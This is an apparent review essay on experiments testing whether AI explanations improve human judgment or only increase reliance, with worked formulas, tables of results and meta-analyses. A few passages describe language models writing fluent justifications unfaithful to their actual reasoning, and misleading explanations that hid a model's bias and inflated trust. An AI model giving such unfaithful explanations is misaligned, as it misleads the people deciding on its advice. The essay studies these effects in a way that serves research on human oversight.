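# Do explanations from AI systems improve human judgment, or only increase reliance?

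## What is an AI explanation, and how would we know if it helped?

An AI explanation is any reason or supporting detail that accompanies an AI system's recommendation, such as highlighted words, similar past cases, or a paragraph of argument. Many AI systems give answers without showing how they arrived at them, and people still have to decide whether to act on those answers. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such systems understandable, hoped that people who saw the reasons would make better decisions than people who saw only the answer. Experimenters have tested this by giving people decisions to make, with and without explanations, and counting the right answers. A higher score is hard to interpret, because people can raise their scores either by getting better at telling the AI's good advice from its bad advice or by agreeing more often with an AI that is usually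 right.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to look at photographs of meals and decide whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. For a photograph of churros with chocolate, a simulated AI gave a recommendation and, as its explanation, showed four photographs of plates that it counted as similar and placed on the same side of the threshold. The recommendation was wrong because the AI had mistaken the churros for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the four photographs contained evidence of this mistake. Someone who compares the pictures carefully will notice it and overrule the AI, but someone who only glances at the same four plates may become more confident that the AI is right.

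### Kinds of explanation

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) illustrates several common kinds of explanation with one example. A model uses a customer's review to predict whether the customer will buy a product. The review calls the product expensive but of high quality and very useful. An explanation by highlighted features marks the words that influenced the prediction most, here "expensive", "high quality" and "very useful". For images, the same method produces a heat map of the regions that mattered. Highlighting doesn't show whether a word counts for or against a purchase, so the reader has to work out that "expensive" counts against it.

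A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have predicted no purchase if the review had called the product expensive and not very useful. A written reason puts the argument into sentences, such as "The price is a drawback, but the quality and usefulness outweigh it, so the customer will buy." Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, produce written reasons on request. When a model sets out its reasons step by step, researchers call the result a chain of thought.

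The four plates in the churros case are an explanation by similar examples. On the same task, Buçinca and colleagues also tried listing the main ingredients the AI had recognised. They call the plates inductive, because the reader has to generalise from examples, and the ingredient list deductive, because the reader applies stated facts about ingredients to the meal. The two formats had quite different effects.

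All these formats raise the question of what an explanation should be true to. Agarwal and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning, and plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) adds truthfulness, meaning agreement with the facts or the source material. If the AI in the meal task had been real, its four plates would have been faithful but not truthful. A language model can write a fluent justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer. For example, it may reverse its verdict after someone swaps the order of the options, then justify the new one.

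I think an explanation that doesn't faithfully describe how an AI reached its answer can still help a person decide, if it lets them check whether the answer is right.

A model that solves 2x + 5 = 15 and answers x = 5 may explain that it subtracted 5 from both sides and then divided by 2. A reader can check these steps, and so the answer, even if the model computed it differently. Verification means using an explanation in this way, to check whether a recommendation is right and not only to understand it. Whether the explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer matters more when the reader cannot check the content and wants to know whether to trust the system at all. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid the bias than when truthful ones revealed it.

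The argument for explanations is that people and AI systems make different mistakes, so a pair of them should be able to beat either one alone if the person knows when to overrule the AI. Someone who can see the grounds for a recommendation can check them against what she knows and reject advice that rests on bad ones. Herrera also gives explanations a moral purpose, because someone whom a bank has refused a loan needs reasons to contest the refusal. Similarly, since 2 August 2026, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act has given people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI's role in certain high-risk decisions that harm them. However, a 2026 EU amendment postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that determine which of these systems count as high-risk, along with Article 14's requirement of human oversight for them.

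If explanations did nothing for accuracy, they could still serve moral and legal purposes, but the argument that they improve decisions would fail. That argument depends on people keeping good advice and rejecting bad advice, which experimenters can observe.

### Reliance and discernment

Reliance means following the AI's recommendation in one's final decision, whether or not one trusts the system. Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, underreliance is rejecting a right one, and appropriate reliance is accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

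Nobody accepts every correct recommendation and rejects every wrong one, so the useful measure is discernment, which is the acceptance rate when the AI is right minus the acceptance rate when it is wrong. Someone who accepts 85% of correct recommendations and 60% of wrong ones has a discernment of 25 points. Someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or decides by tossing a coin has a discernment of zero.

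Complementary performance is a more demanding standard, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either does alone. A pair can do better than the unaided person but worse than the AI alone, in which case leaving the decision to the AI would have given better results.

Acceptance of AI advice can be hard to measure, because a person may give the same answer as the AI without having been influenced by it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and 20 of them used some version of a procedure that addresses this problem. Participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, then answer again. Experimenters can count how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they kept a right answer despite wrong advice. But answering first may also make people more careful. Buçinca and colleagues point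 to work by Green and Chen in which people decided best when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

### Why more right answers need not mean better judgment

For a task with two possible answers, the relation between reliance and accuracy is exact. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right, a the acceptance rate when it is right, and b the acceptance rate when it is wrong. The person ends up with the right answer in two situations: the AI is right and she accepts, which happens in a share p·a of cases, or the AI is wrong and she rejects, which happens in a share (1 − p)·(1 − b). With two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. So

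final accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b).

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and a person accepts 85% of its right recommendations and rejects 40% of its wrong ones. Her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.76, or 76%.

An explanation that makes every recommendation a little more persuasive, whatever its merits, might raise both acceptance rates by 5 points. Her accuracy would then be 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 79%, a gain of 3 points. She would be no better at telling good advice from bad, because her discernment would still be 25 points. If the AI were right only half the time, the same rise in both rates would leave her accuracy at 62.5%.

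| Case | AI accuracy (p) | Accepts when right (a) | Accepts when wrong (b) | Discernment | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 76% |
| Both rates up 5 points | 80% | 90% | 65% | 25 points | 79% |
| Fewer wrong answers accepted | 80% | 85% | 45% | 40 points | 79% |
| Accepts everything | 80% | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 80% |
| Weak AI | 50% | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 62.5% |
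| Weak AI, both rates up 5 points | 50% | 90% | 65% | 25 points | 62.5% |

The second and third rows both end at 79% accuracy. In one, the person has come to agree with the AI more often, and in the other she has learned to catch many of its mistakes. An experimenter who reports only final accuracy cannot tell which happened.

If an explanation raises the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect AI advice by the same amount d, accuracy changes by (2p − 1)·d, where p is the share of cases in which the AI is right. Accuracy rises if the AI is right more than half the time and falls if it is right less than half the time. An explanation that only persuades people to accept the AI's advice will therefore look helpful in any experiment where the AI is usually right.

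The same formula shows how hard complementary performance is to achieve. To beat the AI, a person has to gain more by rejecting wrong advice than she loses by rejecting right advice. When the AI is right 80% of the time, right recommendations are four times as common as wrong ones, so her rejection rate for wrong ones must be more than four times her rate for right ones. The person at the starting point rejects 40% of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones, a ratio of less than three, so she would score higher by accepting every recommendation.

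The meal experiment illustrates the formula. Its simulated AI was right in 75% of cases. With the ingredient list, people answered correctly 81% of the time when the AI was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong, so they accepted 52% of its mistakes. With the similar plates, the figures were 78% and 63%, so they accepted only 37% of its mistakes. The formula gives overall accuracies of about 73% for the ingredients and 74% for the plates, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in overall performance between the formats. Discernment, however, was 29 points with the ingredients and 41 points with the plates, an important difference that overall accuracy doesn't show.

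If a task has more than two options, the formula gives only an upper limit on a person's accuracy, because she can reject the AI's wrong answer and then pick another wrong one. Discernment is also hard to interpret when acceptance rates are near 0% or 100%. A person who already accepts 98% of right recommendations can accept few more, so a general rise in agreement will mostly show up as more accepted mistakes, and her discernment will fall even if she spots errors as well as before. It is safest to report both acceptance rates along with the AI's accuracy.

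### What the design of an experiment can show

Even when a study reports both rates, the measured benefit of explanations depends on the baseline. Buçinca and colleagues compared people with no AI, people who saw AI recommendations alone, and people who saw recommendations with explanations. The groups answered 46%, 68% and 74% of the questions correctly, respectively. Explained recommendations therefore raised accuracy by 28 points over no AI and by 6 points over recommendations alone. Only the second comparison isolates what the explanations added.

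The 6-point gain could have come without any change in discernment. If the AI is right three times in four, accepting its correct and incorrect answers each 12 points more often would produce the whole gain, and the totals cannot rule this out. The sample was also small. Of the 102 people in the analysis, 19 had AI-only support, and the statistical test appears to have treated roughly 2,000 answers as independent, although answers from the same person tend to be similar. The researchers repeated the experiment and report the same main results. The 74% score is about what the AI would have achieved alone.

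A stricter baseline also shows people the AI's confidence, such as 60% on a doubtful case and 95% on a clear one. This figure is easy to display and already indicates where to be careful, so there is little reason to ask people to read an explanation that does no better. Some experiments also include a sham explanation. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. Those who saw the AI's answer with a randomly generated heat map accepted it more often and scored higher than those who saw the answer alone. Random highlighting contains no information about whether the AI is right, so the higher scores are hard to explain except by people agreeing more often with an AI that was better at the task than they were.

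When an AI outperforms people on nearly every kind of case, people do best by accepting all its advice, so anything that makes them more likely to accept it will raise their scores. An experiment with such an AI can show whether explanations make people more compliant. It has little power to show whether they make people more discerning, and almost none to show complementary performance, because the person has so little to contribute. An experiment in which the person and the AI are about equally accurate leaves much more room for discernment and complementary performance.

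For a long time, experimenters more often asked people how much they trusted a system than tracked their decisions, which is harder. Raees and Papangelis object that a person may report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with her, which does not show whether she relies on it appropriately. They also criticize two popular behavioural measures, how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer, because neither takes account of whether the AI was right.

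The meal experiment supports their complaint about stated trust. People reported more trust in the AI with explanations (3.56 on a five-point scale) than without (3.17). They also preferred the ingredient lists to the similar plates. With the lists, 65% said they trusted the AI more and 68% found it more helpful. Yet they let more of the AI's mistakes through with the lists than with the similar plates. A designer who relied on users' preferences would therefore have chosen the worse format for catching mistakes.

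Many studies replace the real decision with a proxy task, typically predicting what the AI will decide, on the theory that someone who can predict a system understands it. Buçinca and colleagues ran this version too, with 183 people, the same sort of photographs and the same two formats. The preferences reversed. People trusted the AI with the similar plates slightly more (3.55 against 3.40), and 62% said they would rather use it. Their predictions were 64% accurate with both formats, so the proxy task gave no sign that one format would be better at exposing mistakes.

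Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because the two tasks took different amounts of effort. To predict an AI's decision from its explanation, a person has to study the explanation, but when she is judging the meal herself, she can take the recommendation and move on. The researchers found some support for this by accident when they asked 11 people to think aloud while making the real decision. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task, and the researchers suspect that talking made them attend to explanations they would otherwise have skimmed. The sample was too small to settle anything and, unlike the online one, consisted mostly of graduate students. But the suspicion is reasonable, and it bears on any laboratory finding in which the set-up itself made people read carefully.

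### Could an ideal reasoner have done better?

One criticism of these experiments, from decision theory, concerns the meaning of "overreliance" more than how it is counted. Saying that people rely too much implies that they should have done something else. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that an experiment gives grounds for calling its participants biased only if a perfectly rational agent, given exactly the same information, could have worked out the best response.

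They illustrate the trouble with an invented study of flight bookings. Participants see the details of 20 flights and decide whether to book each one. An AI predicts whether each flight will be delayed and shows its "confidence", and half of the participants also see which features drove the prediction. Everyone starts with $10 and loses 50 cents for each late flight they book and each on-time flight they pass up. The researchers tell participants that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are late, and they give no feedback. Suppose the group with explanations follows more of the AI's wrong predictions, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

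To decide on a flight, an ideal reasoner in that study would need the probability of a delay given everything on the screen. Participants aren't told the base rate of delays. The confidence figure could stand in for it if it gave the probability that the AI is right, given both the flight's features and the AI's prediction, but participants can't know that this is what "confidence" means. They will interpret it differently, and the researchers will score them all against a standard that none of them was given.

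This mistake is common. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021 and judged that 39 of them set tasks to which their test applies. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to find the best response in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. Only 7 of the 39 paid participants by the same rule later used to judge their decisions.

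When an experiment leaves out base rates and participants draw on their own knowledge of flights or food, as they would in the real world, Hullman and colleagues argue that it partly measures how closely participants' prior beliefs happen to match the researchers' data. They accept that if experimenters randomly assign people to see explanations or not, and the two groups decide differently, the explanations caused the difference. A change in a and b is therefore a finding about behaviour, whether or not anyone was irrational. But it doesn't show that the people who accepted wrong advice reasoned badly. When an AI is right 80% of the time and nothing on the screen shows which answers are wrong, accepting a wrong one is often sensible.

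Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turn this last point into a measurement in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They observe that the usual definitions can contradict each other, as they do for the person in the worked example. She makes 24 errors in 100 cases, 12 of them from accepting wrong advice, which looks like overreliance. But she would have made only 20 errors by accepting everything, which suggests that she relied too little.

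Guo and colleagues propose looking only at the cases in which the person and the AI disagree, and measuring both how often the person sides with the AI and whether they do so in the right cases. In an invented example, a person working alone gets 70 of 100 two-option cases right and the AI gets 80. They disagree on 30, of which the AI gets 20 right and the person 10. Always following the AI scores 80, which Guo and colleagues call the rational baseline, the best result available without looking at individual cases. Someone with enough information to pick the right side every time would side with the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements and score 90, which is the benchmark. With poorer information, the benchmark would be lower.

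A real participant might also side with the AI in 20 of the 30 cases, but not always the right ones. Suppose the AI is right in 14 of those 20, and she is right in 4 of the 10 where she keeps her own answer. She scores 78. She relies on the AI as often as she should, but she still loses 12 points, which is more than the most she could have added to the AI's own score. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss, and they distinguish it from reliance loss, which comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely. Telling her to trust the AI more often or less often would not help her.

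A reanalysis of the data from Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment found that always following the AI beat the participants in practically every condition, and that even an ideal reasoner could barely improve on it. The reanalysis concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI together do better than either alone. The experiment did show that people who saw heat maps lost about as much from misjudging how much to rely on the AI as people who saw a statement of its accuracy. However, those who saw the accuracy statement were better at picking when to rely on it.

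Guo and colleagues also point out in a footnote that an explanation that comes entirely from the case and the AI's recommendation contains nothing that an ideal reasoner with both could not already have used. To help real people, such an explanation must make up for some of what they overlook or lack the time or knowledge to work out. In their reanalysis of a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where the AI was about as accurate as the people, nearly all of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's advice in the wrong cases, and hardly any came from relying on it too much overall.

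## What happened when AI recommendations came with explanations?

By 2020, several published experiments had found that people who saw an AI's recommendation with its reasons got more answers right than people working alone, which looked like evidence that explanations improve decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed eight of these results and concluded that in every case the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. The paper gives comparable figures for all but a trivia game, and this table includes six of the eight.

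| Task | Measure | People alone | AI alone | People with explained AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (2019) | Accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (2020) | Accuracy | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Predicting income | Accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat in meals | Accuracy | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting low blood oxygen in surgery | Ranking score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
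| Estimating apartment prices | Average error | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

When an AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, they can raise their scores just by agreeing with it more often. Bansal and colleagues also suspected that people in this situation seldom catch the AI's mistakes because they tend to make the same ones. So they ran a test in which the people and the AI were about equally accurate.

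### An AI about as accurate as the people

Some participants judged whether beer reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative, and others did the same for book reviews. A third group answered four-option multiple-choice reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test.

The researchers chose questions so that the AI would be about as accurate as people working alone. In a pilot, unaided people judged 87% of beer reviews and 85% of book reviews correctly, and got 67% of law questions right. The researchers picked 50 clear-cut reviews of each kind, of which the AI got 42 right (84%), and 20 law questions, of which it got 13 right (65%).

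The AI was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that the researchers trained further for each task. It could choose an answer but not write a justification. For the reviews, a standard technique called LIME estimated which words had pushed the AI towards its answer, and the screen highlighted them. No automatic method gave usable reasons for the law questions, so one of the researchers condensed the explanations in an exam-preparation book to at most two sentences each. The book justified only the correct options, so the researchers wrote arguments for the wrong ones in the same style, meant to sound as convincing as the book's explanations. Readers saw these arguments when the AI chose a wrong answer.

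Each participant worked under one condition, chosen at random:

- no AI at all;
- the AI's answer and its confidence, adjusted beforehand on the review tasks to match how often it was right;
- the same, plus reasons for the AI's answer;
- the same, plus reasons for its top two answers, so that the reader also saw the case against the recommendation;
- an adaptive version, which gave reasons for one answer when the AI was confident and for two when it was not.

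On the review tasks, a further group saw adaptive explanations with highlights that a researcher had picked by hand.

Workers on the review tasks earned 50 cents for taking part, 25 cents for a closing survey and 5 cents for each correct answer. They got another 50 cents if they scored above 90%, or a dollar if they scored above 95%. The AI scored 84%, so nobody could earn this bonus by copying it. The law questions paid 30 cents per correct answer, with bonuses of $1, $2 and $3 for reaching 30%, 50% and 85%. A person who copied the AI on these questions would have earned the $2 bonus. Participants learned after each case whether they had been right.

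The experiment had 1,626 participants, which is probably the number who finished. Bansal and colleagues describe the 1,626 as recruits, of whom 84% passed a screening test on the review tasks and 35% on the law questions, but they also report about 100 people in each of 17 conditions, or roughly 1,700 in total.

### What the explanations changed

On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw the reasons for that answer scored 88%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised accuracy relative to people alone by only 2.2% on the book reviews and by 20.1% on the law questions. Adding reasons brought no significant gain on either task. Every assisted group on every task achieved complementary performance, meaning it did better than both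 people alone and the AI alone. The AI's answer and confidence were enough to achieve this without reasons.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, people who saw reasons for the AI's answer were more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. As a result, they did better than the confidence-only group when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

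The AI was right on 84% of the beer reviews. By the accuracy formula, acceptance of its wrong answers must have risen about five times as much as acceptance of its right ones for the gains and losses to cancel. This is probably partly because the reviews were easy, so people were already accepting most of the AI's correct answers.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, people who saw its reasons were 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people found it easy to judge the reviews that the AI got wrong. After seeing it fail on obvious cases, they may have learned to discount its advice, however convincing its reasons. Participants' written comments fit this account. In a sample of them, 30% of people judging book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and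 11% for law questions. One person stopped taking its advice after it led to two wrong answers.

This account is incomplete because the confidence-only group saw the same reviews in the same order, with the same feedback. Obvious mistakes can explain why both groups grew wary, but not why the group with explanations did better, unless the highlights made the mistakes more obvious. The exception may also be due to the particular examples used. Each task had only seven or eight wrong recommendations, and every participant saw the same ones. With 100 people in each group, we can measure precisely how people respond to those mistakes, but much more roughly how they respond to AI mistakes in general.

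### Showing the other side

Giving reasons for two answers was meant to stop people from settling on one too early. If a review opens with praise and ends in disappointment, and the AI highlights only the praise, a hurried reader may never reach the ending. Highlighting the most negative passage in a second colour makes it harder to miss. In an early pilot with 50 people per condition, people who saw reasons for both answers accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes than people who saw reasons for one, but they also made less use of its correct answers.

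The adaptive version was meant to provide both benefits. On the reviews, it added the opposing reasons only when the AI's confidence fell below its median of about 89%. It partly worked, since people agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but they were no more accurate than people who saw only the confidence figure. People who always saw reasons for both answers were no more accurate than that group either.

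Bansal and colleagues offer two reasons. People still had to spot the mistakes that the AI made confidently, and when they doubted the AI, they had to find the right answer themselves. The make-up of the reviews suggests another difficulty. Seven of the AI's eight mistakes in each set fell below the confidence threshold, but so did 18 correct answers. A reader who simply became more sceptical of answers below the threshold would therefore have rejected good advice along with the bad.

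Hand-picked highlights did not significantly change accuracy on the beer reviews compared with automatic ones, although more people found them useful (53% against 38%). Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. Of those whose comments the researchers analysed, 17 (about 5%) described checking the AI's reasoning against the text, and 29 said the highlights helped them read faster. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law questions and also found no significant gain from explanations, which had not significantly reduced either discrimination loss or reliance loss.

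The participants were online workers doing tasks that needed no special training. They saw the AI's answer from the start, with its highlights laid over the text they had to judge. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that this made it almost impossible to think about a review independently, and they suggest showing the AI's view only after the person has answered.

### Other tasks and other kinds of reasons

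Several other experiments from these years also found that explanations did not improve accuracy, but their results differ on whether explanations make people accept more bad advice.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that explanations did not change how often people accepted the AI's predictions. They asked 300 online workers to predict either whether a person had a high income, using census records, or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, using criminal records. In each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw an AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with a rule that explained it. The rule listed a few facts about the person that were enough to determine the AI's prediction, whatever the other facts were. The AI was right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending.

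When predicting income, people with AI help did better than people working alone, and the difference between those who saw explanations and those who didn't was not significant (p = 0.28). When predicting reoffending, neither group with AI help did measurably better than people working alone, who scored about 64%. Of the 200 people who had AI help, 14 scored higher than the AI, and only 4 of them had seen explanations. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and explanations did not change how often they followed either. However, the researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a shift of a few points.

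*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) provides much less evidence on explanations, because only nine people saw any. Participants again predicted income. They made their own guess, saw the AI's, and then chose between them. The researchers deliberately included many cases on which the AI was unsure, which lowered its accuracy to 75%. People alone scored about 65%.

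In a first experiment with 72 people, those who saw the AI's confidence switched to its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%. They had learned when to trust it, but their accuracy did not improve. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, and the AI was slightly more accurate even on those, so relying on their own judgment when they distrusted it did not help.

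The nine people in the second experiment saw a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the AI's prediction. They were no more accurate than people without the chart and, like them, switched to the AI's prediction about equally often whether the AI was sure or unsure. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people checked whether the top reasons sounded sensible. For example, a chart might give marital status as the main reason for predicting a high income, which sounds equally sensible whether the AI is nearly certain or nearly guessing.

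An AI can also explain a recommendation by forecasting its consequences. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 people to approve or refuse 12 loans with help from an AI that was right about 8 of them. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw which features most influenced the AI's recommendation, and a third saw the profit or loss the AI forecast for each choice.

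People accepted 62.0% of the wrong recommendations without explanations, 62.5% with the list of features, and 70.9% with the forecasts. The forecast group also accepted slightly more of the right ones, about 84% compared with 80% without explanations, so accuracy was about 66% with or without forecasts. Discernment, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations, fell from about 18 points to 13. This is the same pattern as on Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews, but it comes from a pilot, and the rise in accepted mistakes was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Most of that rise came from advice to refuse a loan that the AI predicted would lose money. Jakubik and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

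### When people can see the whole model

The largest of these projects went further and tested the effect of showing people the model itself. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 online workers and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression, a formula that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of a feature. Some saw the formula, which added $350,000 for every bathroom, for example, and others saw only its predicted price. The formula used either two features or eight.

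People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what price the model would give. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the price from the eight-feature version, even though the model's estimates were more accurate than their own.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula badly overpriced. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels. In a third experiment, people estimated every price before they knew that there was a model, and seeing the formula made no difference. In the fourth, people who saw the formula again corrected the mistake less, unless they were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms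 and bathrooms. The researchers think that the details of the formula had distracted people from how unusual the apartment was. Seeing the formula also did not make people better at using the model's good advice.

The researchers knew what sort of apartment the model would misprice because they had found the flaw by reading its formula. Seeing a model's formula can therefore help someone looking for its faults, even if it hinders someone estimating a price.

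The third experiment suggests that people judge better if they commit to an answer before the AI can influence them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea using data from ten earlier sets of decisions, including the beer and book reviews. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. In calculations from the recorded decisions, this procedure beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. It also beat explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, roughly tied in two, and lost in three. All three losses came from Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where people alone did little better than chance.

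These gains come mostly from greater agreement with the AI. When people who received advice had first disagreed with it, they switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. In such cases, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. The gap between the two rates is only slightly wider for the second person (18 points against 14), and the extra agreement improves accuracy because the AI was right 77% of the time across the datasets. The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

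### Revealing the answer first and the reasons afterwards

Every model that produced recommendations in the experiments up to 2022 is now outdated. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a linear formula, Zhang and colleagues and Jakubik and colleagues used models built from decision trees, and Alufaisan and colleagues used a small neural network and an older type of classifier. The most advanced model was RoBERTa. The experiments are still good evidence about how people respond to highlights, rules and charts beside a recommendation, but weak evidence about how they respond to AI systems that can argue for their own answers.

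Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used newer models and separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students puzzles in which they had to pick, from eight options, the panel missing from a grid of abstract shapes. Students answered alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation, rating their confidence from 1 to 5 each time. In one block of puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 language model from Anthropic, provided the choice and a written rationale. In the other, DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles, provided the choice, and the explanation was a heat map of the regions that had influenced it.

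The explanations made students more confident in their answers but not more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when students saw the AI's choice, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Confidence was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the AI's choice, and 3.81 after the explanation.

This result matches Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations don't improve accuracy, but not their finding that explanations help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong. When the AI was wrong, students were right 34% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 65% to 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study's design may partly explain why accuracy barely changed. Students saw the explanation just after settling on an answer with the AI's choice in view, and they may not have wanted to change their answer again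 so soon. A sample of 27 people is also too small to rule out a modest effect.

A follow-up avoided the first of these problems by showing everything at once. Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five groups and gave each student 10 hard puzzles, six of which the AI got right. Students working alone scored 24.6%, and the four groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. On the puzzles the AI got wrong, students who read Claude's rationales found the right answer only 16.2% of the time, the lowest rate of any group with AI help, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the AI's probability for each option. This looks like the older pattern, in which explanations make the AI's mistakes harder to notice, but the differences in these rates just missed significance (p = 0.055).

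The same researchers then got the opposite result on law-school admission questions. Eighty students, 20 in each group, answered 10 questions with ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them. Students who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. The students who saw explanations accepted more of its correct answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and were more often right when it was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%). Students who saw explanations written by experts, taken from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, scored 55.5%.

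Better judgment should bring gains on both counts, and none of the earlier experiments produced gains this large. One possible reason is that the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to comment briefly on each of the four options and showed its output unedited, so students may have read an analysis of the alternatives as well as a case for the AI's choice. The explanations were also compared with poor confidence figures. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and the group that saw its probabilities scored only 47.0%.

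The groups were small. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy and for recovery from mistakes, so one is probably a copying error. They changed the task, the model and the style of explanation between the puzzles and the law questions, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their experiments which change made the difference.

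## What do the studies show when their results are pooled?

Most experiments on explanations are too small to detect a gain of two or three percentage points, and an unusual task or a few odd test cases can skew the result of any one experiment. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. To compare different kinds of scores, meta-analysts use a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

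### The first two meta-analyses

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) narrowed 393 search results to nine articles. It included only experiments that measured accuracy on classification tasks, where people choose among fixed options, and that gave each kind of help to a separate group. Across 33 comparisons, people helped by an AI with explanations scored 0.59 higher than people working alone.

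Only 11 comparisons, with 999 observations, also had a group that saw the AI's answer without an explanation. In these, scores averaged 0.07 standard deviations higher with the explanation (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). A standard deviation in those experiments was typically 5 to 12 percentage points, so the estimated gain is less than one point of accuracy, and the top of the interval is less than four.

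The individual results varied widely. The worst, −0.55, came from Alufaisan and colleagues' test of predicting reoffending. The best, 1.36, came from an experiment on choosing insulin doses in which the AI justified its advice with examples, but only 15 people saw the examples. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new experiment could lie between −0.59 and 0.74, so the pooled figure is of little use for predicting whether a particular explanation will help or hurt.

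Their choice of baseline also matters. They counted a confidence figure as a kind of explanation, so two of the 11 comparisons measure the effect of adding a confidence figure to a bare answer. Bansal and colleagues had no group that saw only a bare answer, so their much larger experiment is not among the 11.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled far more data, with 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help, with or without explanations, outscored people alone by 0.64. But they scored 0.23 below the better of the person alone and the AI alone, so on average there was no complementary performance.

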